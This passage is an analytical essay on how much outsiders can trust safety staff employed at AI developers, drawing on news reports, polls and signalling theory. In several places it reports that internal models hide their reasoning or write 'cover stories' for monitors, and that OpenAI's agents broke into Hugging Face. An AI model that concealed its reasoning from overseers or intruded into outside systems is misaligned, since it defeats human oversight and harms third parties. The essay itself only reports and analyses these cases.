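# The Credibility of AI Safety Staff Who Seek Reform While Employed

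## Who are the insiders, and what do they ask others to believe?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. They employ safety staff to find, measure or reduce the risks of the systems their colleagues build. Some of these staff think their employer is taking risks it should not take, but they stay because they believe an employee can change decisions that outsiders cannot. "Insider" here means a current employee of this kind who is trying to change the company.

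Insiders need not work on safety. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people backed a petition for "pacing the frontier" of AI development, one of several letters that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen people with knowledge of the companies' internal debates, most of them unnamed. They told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees" (IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*). Americans who do hear from them cannot run the models themselves, so they will have to decide how much to believe.

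### What safety staff do, and who decides

OpenAI is a convenient example because it has published a good deal about how its safety work runs. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 describes roughly the following process. Staff write threat models, accounts of how an AI system could contribute to severe harm, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They build tests for the abilities such harm would require, run them before release, and compare the results with a scale of risk tiers. For loss of control, the second of three tiers describes a model that can do an expert's sustained work and reliably evade detection, even by a monitor that reads its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Staff also design safeguards, watch for misuse after release and investigate incidents.

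OpenAI describes the choice of tier as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and no formula derives it from test scores. Outsiders want to hear from the people who ran the tests in large part because the published scores don't show how close the decision was or whether those people agreed with it.

At OpenAI, the executive who oversees the people testing the models also oversees research. Chief research officer Mark Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese in July 2026, in a new post that combines the two roles, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems and reports to Glaese, according to ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle*. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks.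 OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson said the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom report to Jain, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test reports and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision on release and may accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision. The people who run the tests are therefore at least two steps removed from the person who decides, and their role is advisory. The chain of command may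 differ at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have their own policies.

Even so, safety staff can affect several sorts of decision:

- Model releases. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 because it judged the model unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Findings of that kind come out of testing.
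- Training runs. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) while it strengthened safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) recounts.
- Safety policies. The same month OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself, a change covered in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Rank matters here. For the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI lists the advisory group and a handful of senior officers as the people who may propose amendments, and an ordinary researcher is not on the list.
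- Lobbying positions. No framework gives researchers a say in these, yet staff told Curi that they had helped to move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards backing a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

It is hard to say how much of this the staff caused. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy positions are driven by what it sees in its own technology. TNW pointed out that when OpenAI slowed work on a model in August, it did not say who had made the decision. Outsiders mostly see the outcome and have to guess at the argument behind it.

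### Influence and independence

An insider's usefulness depends on access that ends when they leave the job. OpenAI allows any employee to request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive material. Employees may also work with models that the public has never seen, and they can argue with the people who make decisions.

Insiders can also threaten to leave, which gives them leverage that former employees lack when they raise the same objections. Top researchers are scarce, and a company that loses their goodwill may lose them too. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for more pressure on AI companies, argues that companies fear their staff will conclude they are working for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talent. He therefore asks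 Anthropic's employees to speak up against a federal bill that their employer had drafted.

Outsiders look for independence. They give more weight to a witness who has nothing to lose by telling the truth or to gain by shading it, and a company's employee doesn't meet that standard. An insider can become more independent by resigning, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September 2026, but then gives up the access and influence that were the reason to stay. An insider who stays keeps both, but continues to give listeners a reason for doubt.

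A few ordinary terms of employment make the bind tighter, and they work in different ways.

Equity is pay in the form of company shares, and vesting is the schedule on which the employee comes to own them. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $2 million, which vest in equal monthly parts over four years. If she resigns after 18 months, she keeps $750,000 worth and forfeits $1.25 million. If the share price has doubled by then, she forfeits $2.5 million. Unvested shares thus give her a reason to keep the job. Vested shares do not, since she would keep them anyway, but they give her a stake in the company's value whether or not she still works there. Curi reports packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, with favourable vesting among the perks. Such pay is a sign of the researcher's bargaining power, but it is also the first thing a sceptic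 will bring up.

A confidentiality duty forbids an employee to disclose the company's private information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids a person to criticise the company. Publishing a test log breaks a confidentiality duty even if the log makes the company look good. An employee who calls the executives reckless discloses nothing, but she breaks a non-disparagement agreement if she has signed one. Until a public outcry in May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements. Confidentiality duties are less notorious but probably matter more for current employees, because the evidence that would persuade an outsider is usually confidential.

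One partial solution is to use a third-party evaluator, an outside body that examines a developer's models or conduct. An embedded evaluator does this work from inside the company. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI gave researchers from two such bodies, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access at its offices, according to Geo.tv's *OpenAI firings* (2026). Evaluators do not rely on the developer for a salary as its staff do, but they still need it to grant them access. OpenAI promises outside testing of a model's abilities only where it judges that a release warrants it, and only "when available and feasible". Six days is also a short time, and an employee who has spent two years with the same systems will know things that a visitor would not think to ask about.

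### Three kinds of claim

Insiders say many things, and it would be a mistake to believe or disbelieve them wholesale.

Some claims are about AI systems, such as "this model is hard to monitor". Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write out a "cover story" to satisfy the people watching. Insiders have an advantage here because they have seen the behaviour. An evaluator with access to the model and its logs could also check the claim, at least in principle, by looking for the same thing. Other claims are forecasts. The Straits Times quoted a September 2026 post in which Mikita Balesni, then at OpenAI, wrote that AI is ">10% likely to kill all humans". Work at a developer may have informed that number, but logs could not confirm it. Many people outside have thought about the same question, and it is not obvious how much credibility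 being an employee should add.

Other claims are about the company, such as "leadership listens" or the reverse. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company may hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to delays in the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. A delay leaves records, so someone could check whether it happened and how long it lasted. It is much harder to check whether executives take the danger seriously, and employees themselves see only part of the evidence. Two researchers could honestly give opposite accounts of the same company if one's manager passes every concern upwards and the other's does not.

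A single remark can contain more than one such claim. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI criticized the company when he posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", then praised its tolerance in the next sentence by saying he was very happy to be allowed to say so. About three weeks later, OpenAI announced the dismissal of three researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Press reports name Korbak as one of the three.

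Insiders also make claims about themselves, the most important of which is "I do more good by staying". They usually argue that if they left, the company would fill the post with someone who cares less about safety. This compares the actual world with one that nobody will observe. It also depends on how good the replacement would be. If the next candidate would do the job about as well, staying makes little difference. And if the company's safety work mostly helps it to sell stronger models sooner, a better safety researcher might even make things worse. Insiders have no special way to settle these questions, and their salary, friends and several years of past choices all favour staying. The claim may still be true, but their expertise about models should add very little to its credibility.

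In conversation, insiders make the three claims together. An insider might say that the model is dangerous, that management understands this, and that she is therefore staying to help. A listener who finds her impressive on the first point can easily accept the other two because of it. Which claim matters also depends on the listener. A legislator drafting a rule on monitoring mostly needs to know about the model, while a graduate deciding whether to accept a job at the same company needs to know whether staying does any good.

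### What "trust" can mean

An insider's credibility is how much good reason outsiders have to believe her, which may differ from how much they do believe her. "I trust her" can mean at least four things. It can mean that she is sincere, and believes what she says; that she is accurate, and her beliefs tend to be true; that she is free to speak, and isn't leaving out anything important; or that she can deliver change, so outsiders can safely rely on her as a check on the company.

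A hypothetical evaluator, Ruth, has found that a new model conceals its reasoning in about one test in twenty, and she wants the release delayed. When a legislator's aide asks her how things are going, she says that hidden reasoning is a serious problem, that leadership is taking it seriously, and that she expects the company to wait.

Ruth is sincere. She is right about the model, because she ran the tests, but wrong about the company's leadership. Her own manager is worried, and she assumes the company shares his worry, when the chief executive has already settled on a release date. She is also not free to speak. Her duty of confidentiality keeps her from giving the figure of one in twenty, and without it "a serious problem" sounds to the aide like what safety people always say. Finally, she cannot deliver a delay. The advisory group recommends one, but the chief executive accepts the risk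 and the model is released on schedule. The aide had dropped plans for a hearing because Ruth seemed so decent, and so relied on her ability to change the company's decision, where she had least to offer.

An insincere insider can still be right. Ruth's colleague Martin cares little about hidden reasoning and raises the alarm because a delay would suit his own project, but his test results are correct. If the company badly needs to keep him, he may also get the delay that Ruth could not. An aide who judged the two by character would then have listened to the wrong one about the release date, though either would have been reliable about the model.

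## Who doubts employed safety staff, and on what grounds?

Few people who follow AI companies are as trusting as that aide, but the doubters disagree with one another. Some campaigners think safety staff change far too little at their companies, while some people in Washington think they change too much. Most doubts have little to do with whether safety staff tell the truth.

### Lending the company a good name

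Some of the harshest critics of employed safety staff share their fears about AI. Remmelt Ellen, who has helped to run AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field, argues that technical safety researchers do more harm than good by working at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Part of his case is that studying how a model might become dangerous can give colleagues ideas for making it more capable. But much of it concerns safety-washing, the use of safety work or safety staff to make a company look more careful than it is. He argues that a company that looks serious about safety can recruit idealistic engineers who would otherwise stay away, and then set them to work on stronger models. It also has an easier time with customers, and with politicians who might have imposed stricter rules.

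None of this requires the safety staff to be insincere. A researcher who truly fears her employer's models is a better advertisement for the company than a cynic would be. Ellen is worried about cases like that of the aide who dropped a hearing because Ruth, who told no lies, seemed so decent.

The usual reply is that if she left, someone less worried would take her post, the safety-washing would continue, and the company would have one fewer person arguing at lunch that the technology could kill everyone. Ellen accepts much of this, but he would rather see less talented and less respectable people take these jobs, because then fewer outsiders would mistake the company for a careful one. He also objects to treating the choice as an individual one. If the whole AI safety community stopped recommending such jobs, its members would have to face what he sees as the companies' failure to keep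 their side of the bargain, and might begin to restrict the companies.

The replacement argument works best for a little-known researcher, because a company can hire another competent engineer but can't easily replace someone publicly known for worrying about AI safety. So a famous insider probably has more influence than her colleagues and also does more for the company's image, and it is hard to see how an outsider could judge which effect is larger.

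Some well-known safety staff say things in public that do little to promote their employer. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade, according to Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*. Doubters, however, can cite Mrinank Sharma, an Anthropic safety researcher who quit in February and said that his team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026).

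### The quarrel over a job board

At 80,000 Hours, the safety-washing dispute was about how to advertise jobs at frontier developers. The careers charity, part of the effective altruism movement, encourages people to choose work by how much good it does, and its job board lists vacancies at these companies. In 2023 Ellen complained to the staff that the "AI safety" listings for OpenAI and Anthropic included an IT support engineer and a product manager, and that the page gave applicants no warning about either company. The charity removed one of the listings he had flagged. Benjamin Hilton, then at 80,000 Hours, replied publicly the next year. He said that the charity did not think safety research at these companies was harmful on balance, and that for some readers a job there, even outside safety, could be the best career step available.

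At about the same time, a forum post, *I have a some questions for the people at 80,000 Hours* (2024), asked whether the charity's job listings made the companies look more ethical. 80,000 Hours is known for wanting to improve the world, so job seekers, investors and users may assume that a company it sends people to is not doing anything terrible.

The argument resumed that summer, after the news about OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements. Critics asked the charity to remove all OpenAI jobs from its job board. They pointed out that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on controlling superhuman AI, had delivered far less, and had then dissolved the team. The board's manager agreed that OpenAI had behaved manipulatively, and no longer trusted it to put safety first. But the manager kept the listings for security and direct safety work, added clearer disclaimers,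 and denied that a listing endorses the employer.

One objection to a charity listing OpenAI jobs seems especially strong. OpenAI is the best-known AI company in the world, and anyone likely to do valuable safety work there will have heard that it is hiring. A listing therefore mostly persuades people who were unsure, by suggesting approval. Disclaimers don't help much, since a reader may conclude that a job must be very valuable if a charity lists it despite the warnings.

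The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a safety job, and how the charity would know if OpenAI started calling ordinary product work "alignment". The manager relied largely on the company's descriptions of its teams, did not expect them to be outright lies, and promised to reconsider if a team's published research stopped matching its description. This test is sensible but slow, and it cannot predict which teams will last. The manager named OpenAI's Preparedness team as a good place to work. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which OpenAI denies. A job title with "safety" in it is therefore weak evidence of someone's current work, and even weaker evidence of what they will be working on a year later.

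### Warnings as marketing

Other sceptics doubt the warnings themselves. Staff who say their company's product could end the world also imply that it is extraordinarily powerful, which can help the company attract investors. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, according to Mint.

Some critics also suspect that the companies want rules that would burden smaller rivals more than themselves. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stoking fear to get such rules. Many Americans hold a milder suspicion. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July poll of 1,690 US adults, found that 43% said regulations drafted by industry are designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% said mainly to protect the public.

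Coxon had a good answer to the charge about money. "I left before any of my equity vested," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had been two months away from vesting. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Even if they believe the warning, these employees cannot say, as Coxon can, that they have nothing to gain from the company's valuation.

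The marketing theory explains a warning like "our next model will be frighteningly capable" quite well, but it explains "our company is gambling with your life" much less well, since that warning could put off recruits and attract investigators. It also explains support for some regulations better than others. An expensive licence that only giant companies could afford might suit Anthropic, but a limit on how fast the strongest models are developed would restrict Anthropic first and leave small companies alone. An outsider who suspects a commercial motive can ask which companies the insider's proposed rule would burden.

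Some sceptics think the insiders are wrong but don't accuse them of bad faith. Amjad Masad, chief executive of the coding company Replit, told Mint that he doubts the "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better successors. He expects bottlenecks that will take years to clear. Masad has a commercial interest too, which favours calm, because he sells tools built on Anthropic's models. The computer scientist Andrew Ng once compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the Pentagon also rejected Coxon's warning, while other AI researchers backed it.

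A warning can be good for business and still be correct. The speaker's motives don't matter once an evaluator has checked a test result, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way. Listeners judge the forecast by the speaker's motives instead, so the accusation that warnings are marketing is most damaging to such forecasts.

### Officials who want a steady counterpart

Officials in Washington have nearly the opposite complaint to Ellen's. Curi found policymakers frustrated with AI companies that oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another. A source close to the administration told her that OpenAI is no longer a leader on policy because its researchers have "neutered" it. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempt to strike a deal with the Pentagon. It is hard to tell how many officials think this way, because the critics Curi cites are unnamed and a White House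 official told her that OpenAI has been an incredible partner, pointing to the voluntary safety accord it had just signed with the president.

The complaint makes most sense as a point about bargaining. If an executive promises the government that her company will support a bill, and her researchers then talk the company out of it, officials will be less likely to believe her next time. They may also wonder whom the researchers speak for, since nobody outside the company chose them, and a letter with several hundred signatures doesn't show what the people who didn't sign think.

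Companies have other reasons to change their positions. Curi's sources say that executives have adapted to a political backlash, and that companies now expect some regulation and want to shape it. These changes alone would lead to many reversals. A company whose models change every few months should perhaps also revise its positions fairly often.

The complaint supports the insiders' credibility. If researchers can embarrass their own executives in front of the White House, they are not just repeating the company's lines. But it also gives outsiders a reason not to rely on whatever the researchers have won, since a company that has reversed itself under pressure may do so again when the pressure comes from another side.

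### "Why do you still build it?"

The most natural doubt comes from people with no stake in these disputes. After Coxon resigned, Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* noted that many people were asking why anyone who thinks AI is a real and growing threat would build it anyway. To many listeners, the obvious answer seems to be that those building it can't really believe what they are saying.

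That inference is too quick, because Ruth's fear depends on how likely a disaster is, while her decision to stay should depend on how much her work changes that likelihood. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. If her work lowers the chance by one in a million, to 9.9999%, then with 8 billion people alive she saves 8,000 lives on average, and it would be strange for her to quit. If her work instead mainly helps the company release stronger models sooner, and so raises the chance by one in a million, it causes 8,000 deaths on average. Insiders often cite the size of the stakes as a reason to stay, but higher stakes increase the harm their work could do as much as the good.

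So Ruth needs another belief to make staying reasonable. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* lists several beliefs that people in the industry hold, and outsiders can check some of them better than others.

One ground for doubt concerns rivals. Anthropic wrote in June that a slowdown that "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically" could leave everyone less safe. This assumes that some rival is close behind and less careful. Outsiders can check the first assumption fairly well by comparing released models, although a company may have something stronger that it hasn't released. To check the second, they can compare safety policies and accident records. They should not put much weight on what staff say about their own employer's relative caution, because if the staff of three companies each think theirs is the most careful, at least two of the groups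 are wrong.

The belief about rivals might justify Anthropic's staying in the race, but it would then justify almost any job at Anthropic, including jobs that make the race faster. It also doesn't explain why arriving first would help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has talked of becoming "the pre-eminent company" in order to pull the rest of the industry along, and Mint complains that he doesn't explain how. A company could make this claim checkable by stating in advance how it would use a lead, for example by halting training for six months to work on safeguards.

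Ruth may instead rely on the belief that researchers can learn to make dangerous AI safe only by working on the dangerous AI itself, and that it will arrive so soon that they have to start now. An outsider can test part of this by reading what safety teams publish and asking whether a university could have done the same work with a public model. If it could, the case for being inside is weaker. Whether disaster is close is much harder to check. If Masad is right about the bottlenecks, there may be plenty of time to study the problem from outside. A person who stays to learn about the danger also needs to be able to recognise when to stop. An outsider can at least ask what finding would make her leave and whether she has written it down.

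Another belief is that Ruth personally changes something a replacement would not. Of these beliefs, it is the hardest for outsiders to check and bears most directly on her own choice. Past cases in which staff influenced their companies show that such influence is possible, but not that Ruth has any.

Some people in the industry think the benefits are worth the risk. NDTV reports that Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10 to 25 per cent, and that he also promises a world without poverty or disease. Those positions are consistent, but the risk also falls on billions of people who haven't agreed to it.

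Staying in the job is easiest to reconcile with the belief that everyone should slow down together and that stopping alone would achieve little. In July 2026, hundreds of AI employees signed an open letter calling for a slowdown. It is also fairly easy to check whether an employee holds this belief sincerely, by looking at whether she publicly supports rules that would bind her own employer.

The fact that Ruth still builds AI is therefore a poor reason to disbelieve her when she says that a model hides its reasoning, though it does justify asking which of these beliefs she is relying on. A clever person can find a belief that reconciles almost any job with almost any fear, so the consistency of her position shouldn't count for much.

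### What the polls measure

Several recent polls measure trust in AI companies. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* both date from September 2026, after the summer's accidents and Coxon's resignation. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) comes from a consultancy that advises business leaders on public opinion. Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025) has a milder result. LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* is a second-hand account of Anthropic's own poll.

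| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US adults | How much they trust the leaders of AI companies | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none at all 45% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times, September 2026 | 1,277 US adults, online | Whether they worry that AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% do |
| Veleonis, May 2026 | 1,566 registered US voters | Which of eight companies they trust most to develop AI responsibly | None or unsure 59%; Google leads with 10% |
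| Fathom, 2025 | Americans | Whom they trust to govern AI | Independent experts 56%, tech companies 50%, federal government 35% |
| Anthropic, in LeoDex | Americans | Whom they trust to make decisions about AI | Independent experts 43%, AI companies 15% |

The figures in the last two rows, 50% and 15%, are too far apart for either to be quoted alone as the level of trust. Fathom asked about "tech companies", which include firms people have used happily for twenty years, while Anthropic asked about AI companies.

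These polls also bear on the safety-washing and marketing arguments, which both depend on safety staff or their warnings improving a company's standing with somebody. If they do improve it, they don't do so with the public. Veleonis found that voters' net opinion of Amodei was -33, compared with -51 for OpenAI's Sam Altman and -3 for Microsoft's Satya Nadella. In a poll of Americans that Euronews (2026) covered, about 75% of respondents distrusted Amodei, and a similar share distrusted the head of Google's parent company. Engineers, investors and legislators may be easier to impress, and Ellen is mostly concerned with them.

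People can also accept a warning without trusting the industry it comes from. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% must therefore hold both views.

There is less evidence about trust in scientists. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a national panel of US adults to compare opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. The survey covered credibility, prudence, bias, willingness to correct errors, and benefit to the public. AI scientists were rated worst overall, and the difference came from one part of the prudence measure, the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. People can believe this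 without thinking that AI scientists lie. The survey also covered all AI scientists, including professors who have never worked for a company.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked US adults whom they trust for guidance on AI safety. A fifth trusted nobody. The trusted sources included AI researchers at universities and non-profits, but the institute's summary does not mention researchers at companies.

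None of these polls measures trust in safety staff at AI developers. Trust in their bosses is not a reliable substitute, since a person who distrusts Altman might trust a researcher who criticises him, or might trust her even less because his company pays her. A useful poll would include separate questions on whether people believe such a researcher about her company's models, about its executives, and about her reasons for staying.

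## How much can an outsider learn from what an employee says?

A poll of that kind would measure whether people believe the researcher. How much they should believe her depends largely on what she would have said if the facts had been different. If Ruth would praise her company's safeguards whether or not they worked, her praise is no evidence that they work.

### Cheap talk

When Ruth tells a legislator's aide that the safeguards are fine, the statement may have the same direct consequences for her whether it is true or false. Economists call such statements cheap talk. The aide may still learn something from them, even if Ruth has an interest in the answer. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. If the two want somewhat different things, the message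 can still convey some information, but only coarsely. The sender in effect reports which of several ranges the truth lies in, but not where in that range.

Suppose the risk from a model is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only Ruth knows it. The aide wants his concern to match the risk. Ruth likes her company and fears a clumsy law, so she wants his concern to be 10 points lower than the risk. She can't usefully give him the exact number. If he took her figures at face value, she would say 40 when the risk was 50. Once he started adding 10, she would say 30, and he would soon learn nothing from her figures.

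A report limited to two words can still be credible, though. Suppose Ruth says "serious" if the risk is above 70 and "moderate" otherwise, and the aide knows this. When he hears "serious", he sets his concern at 85, the middle of the upper range, and when he hears "moderate", he sets it at 35. Ruth has no reason to mislead him. If the risk is 90, she would like his concern to be 80, and 85 is much closer than 35. If the risk is 60, she would like 50, and "moderate" gets her closer. The cutoff is 70 because at that risk she would like his concern to be 60, halfway between 35 and 85.

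Up to five different words could carry meaning if Ruth wanted the aide's concern to be only 2 points too low, but none could if she wanted it 25 points too low. This fits Crawford and Sobel's general finding that talk can be more informative when the two parties' preferences are more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, later found and repaired mistakes in the proof that talk takes this coarse form, but the theorem itself was correct.

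In the example, "serious" covers less than a third of the scale, while "moderate" covers everything else. So the aide learns more from Ruth when she sounds worried than when she sounds calm. If the speaker were a campaigner who wanted the aide's concern to be 10 points too high, the line between the two words would fall at 30, and "serious" would be the vague word. The aide can make these corrections only if he knows which way the speaker leans and roughly how far, and people who follow AI companies disagree about that.

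Some statements are harder to fake. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with another line of theory, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A test log that anyone can verify fits this second theory. Companies with excellent logs would publish them. Companies with good logs would then publish too, so that readers didn't mistake their logs for bad ones. Companies with successively worse logs would follow for the same reason, until readers could assume the worst about any company that kept its logs private. But if a confidentiality duty forbids Ruth to release any log, good or bad, her not releasing one shows only that she is keeping to her contract.

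### Paying to be believed

A speaker can also do something that an insincere person would not find worthwhile. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the classic model of such a costly signal, in which employers cannot tell able applicants from less able ones. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able worker is worth 1. A unit of schooling costs the less able worker 1 in money and effort, but costs the able worker only half as much. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and a wage of 1 to everyone else. The less able worker would have only 0.5 left after the cost of schooling, so he takes the lower wage. The able worker would have 1.25 left, so she goes to school. The employer can then tell them apart, even if the school taught them nothing.

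Schooling works as a signal because it costs the better worker less, a condition that LSE's lecture notes *Signaling and Screening* (2009) put at the centre of the theory. If schooling cost both workers the same, however high the cost, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

Giving up pay or shares often costs sincere and insincere employees the same amount of money, but being believed can be worth more to a sincere one. Imagine that a researcher can make her warning more credible by giving up $1 million in shares. If she thinks her company is endangering everyone, being believed may be worth that much to her. An opportunist who wants a reputation for courage might give up at most $200,000 for it. He would match a sacrifice of $100,000 but not one of $1 million, so only the larger one distinguishes her from him. But $1 million is a huge sacrifice for a junior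 researcher and a small one for someone with $100 million, so an outsider who doesn't know how rich the speaker is can't tell how much the sacrifice shows about their sincerity.

Coxon left before his shares vested, which is strong evidence that he wasn't speaking for the money but much weaker evidence that he was right. Similarly, an employee who expects to lose her job for issuing a warning must feel strongly about it, but if the company would dismiss her whether the warning was true or false, the threat doesn't make her more careful about the facts. A penalty for being wrong would give her more reason to be careful. If Ruth says that a model hides its reasoning in one test in twenty, and an evaluator might soon repeat the test, she risks embarrassment only if she is wrong. A specific claim like this therefore deserves some extra weight even before anyone has checked it.

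### A worked example

It helps to put numbers on all this. The ones below are invented, and nobody has measured them at any AI developer.

An outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's safeguards are inadequate. She then hears from one employee, who may reassure her, warn her or stay silent. If the safeguards are inadequate, the employee reassures her with probability 0.70, warns her with probability 0.10 and stays silent with probability 0.20. If they are adequate, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. The employee strongly prefers to reassure people and usually does so even when the safeguards are inadequate, but rarely raises a false alarm.

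Now imagine 1,000 such companies, of which 200 have inadequate safeguards.

| What the employee does | Companies with inadequate safeguards | Companies with adequate safeguards | Chance that safeguards are inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassures | 140 | 720 | 140 of 860, or 16% |
| Warns | 20 | 8 | 20 of 28, or 71% |
| Stays silent | 40 | 72 | 40 of 112, or 36% |

The likelihood ratio is a shorter way to get the same answers. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A warning is ten times as probable when the safeguards are inadequate as when they are adequate (0.10 against 0.01). The outsider started with odds of 1 to 4 that they were inadequate, and multiplying by ten gives 10 to 4, a probability of 71%. The ratio is about 2.2 for silence and about 0.8 for reassurance.

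A warning shifts the outsider's belief by 51 percentage points, while a reassurance from the same employee shifts it by 4. How much the outsider trusts the employee therefore depends on what the employee says.

The reassurance is still some evidence. Hanson's *Calibrate Your Ad Response* makes the general point with car advertisements. If seeing an advert makes you think better of a car, then not seeing one should make you think worse of it, because you should not expect information to move your estimate in either direction on average. The three results in the example follow this rule, since they average 20% when weighted by how often each occurs. An outsider who treats every warning as alarming and every reassurance as worthless is making a mistake, because she can expect, before anyone has spoken, to become more worried.

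### What fear does to the evidence

Suppose the company now gets a reputation for punishing critics, and employees become half as likely to warn. The probability of a warning falls to 0.05 if the safeguards are inadequate and 0.005 if they are adequate. The employees who would have warned stay silent instead, so the probabilities of silence rise to 0.25 and 0.095.

Among the 1,000 companies, there are now 10 justified warnings and 4 false ones. When an employee gives a warning, the chance that the company's safeguards are inadequate is still 71%, but the outsider hears half as many warnings. Employees now stay silent at 50 companies with inadequate safeguards and 76 with adequate ones, so the chance of inadequate safeguards when an employee is silent rises from 36% to about 40%.

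Being more suspicious of silence is a poor substitute for the lost warnings. Suppose an investigator has time to look into 14 companies. She can expect to find 10 with inadequate safeguards if she follows the 14 warnings, but only between 5 and 6 if she picks 14 silent companies at random. The random picks find fewer because the companies whose employees were afraid to warn about inadequate safeguards are mixed in with many others.

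The chance of inadequacy given a warning stayed at 71% only because fear suppressed true and false warnings equally, which need not happen. The people who still speak up may mostly be those with very good evidence. If false warnings fell by nine-tenths and true ones by half, the chance would rise to 93%. Or careful people may go quiet while rash ones carry on as before. If only the true warnings halved, the chance would fall to 56%. Without knowing who is afraid, an outsider can't tell whether a warning from a frightened workforce is stronger or weaker evidence than one from a relaxed workforce.

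An employee may also stay silent for reasons other than fear, such as having nothing to report or keeping a promise. Advisers can also withhold information for their own purposes. *Competence and Advice* (Denisenko, Hafer and Landa, 2024) studies a related question, how much advisers know and how that relates to what they tell. Silence is evidence about the safeguards only if the employee would have been more likely to speak had the facts been different.

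How the outsider heard the warning also matters. In the example, she listened to one particular employee. Suppose instead that the company has 100 safety staff, that each decides independently whether to warn, with the same probabilities as before, and that she reads in the news that at least one has warned. There is a 63% chance that somebody will warn even if the safeguards are adequate, and it is nearly certain if they are inadequate. The news should therefore raise her estimate of the probability that they are inadequate from 20% to only about 28%. She would learn much more from knowing how many of the 100 agree. In practice, colleagues share evidence, friends and fears, so their warnings are not independent, and ten warnings based on the same test result may provide little more evidence than one.

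### Why consult a biased adviser?

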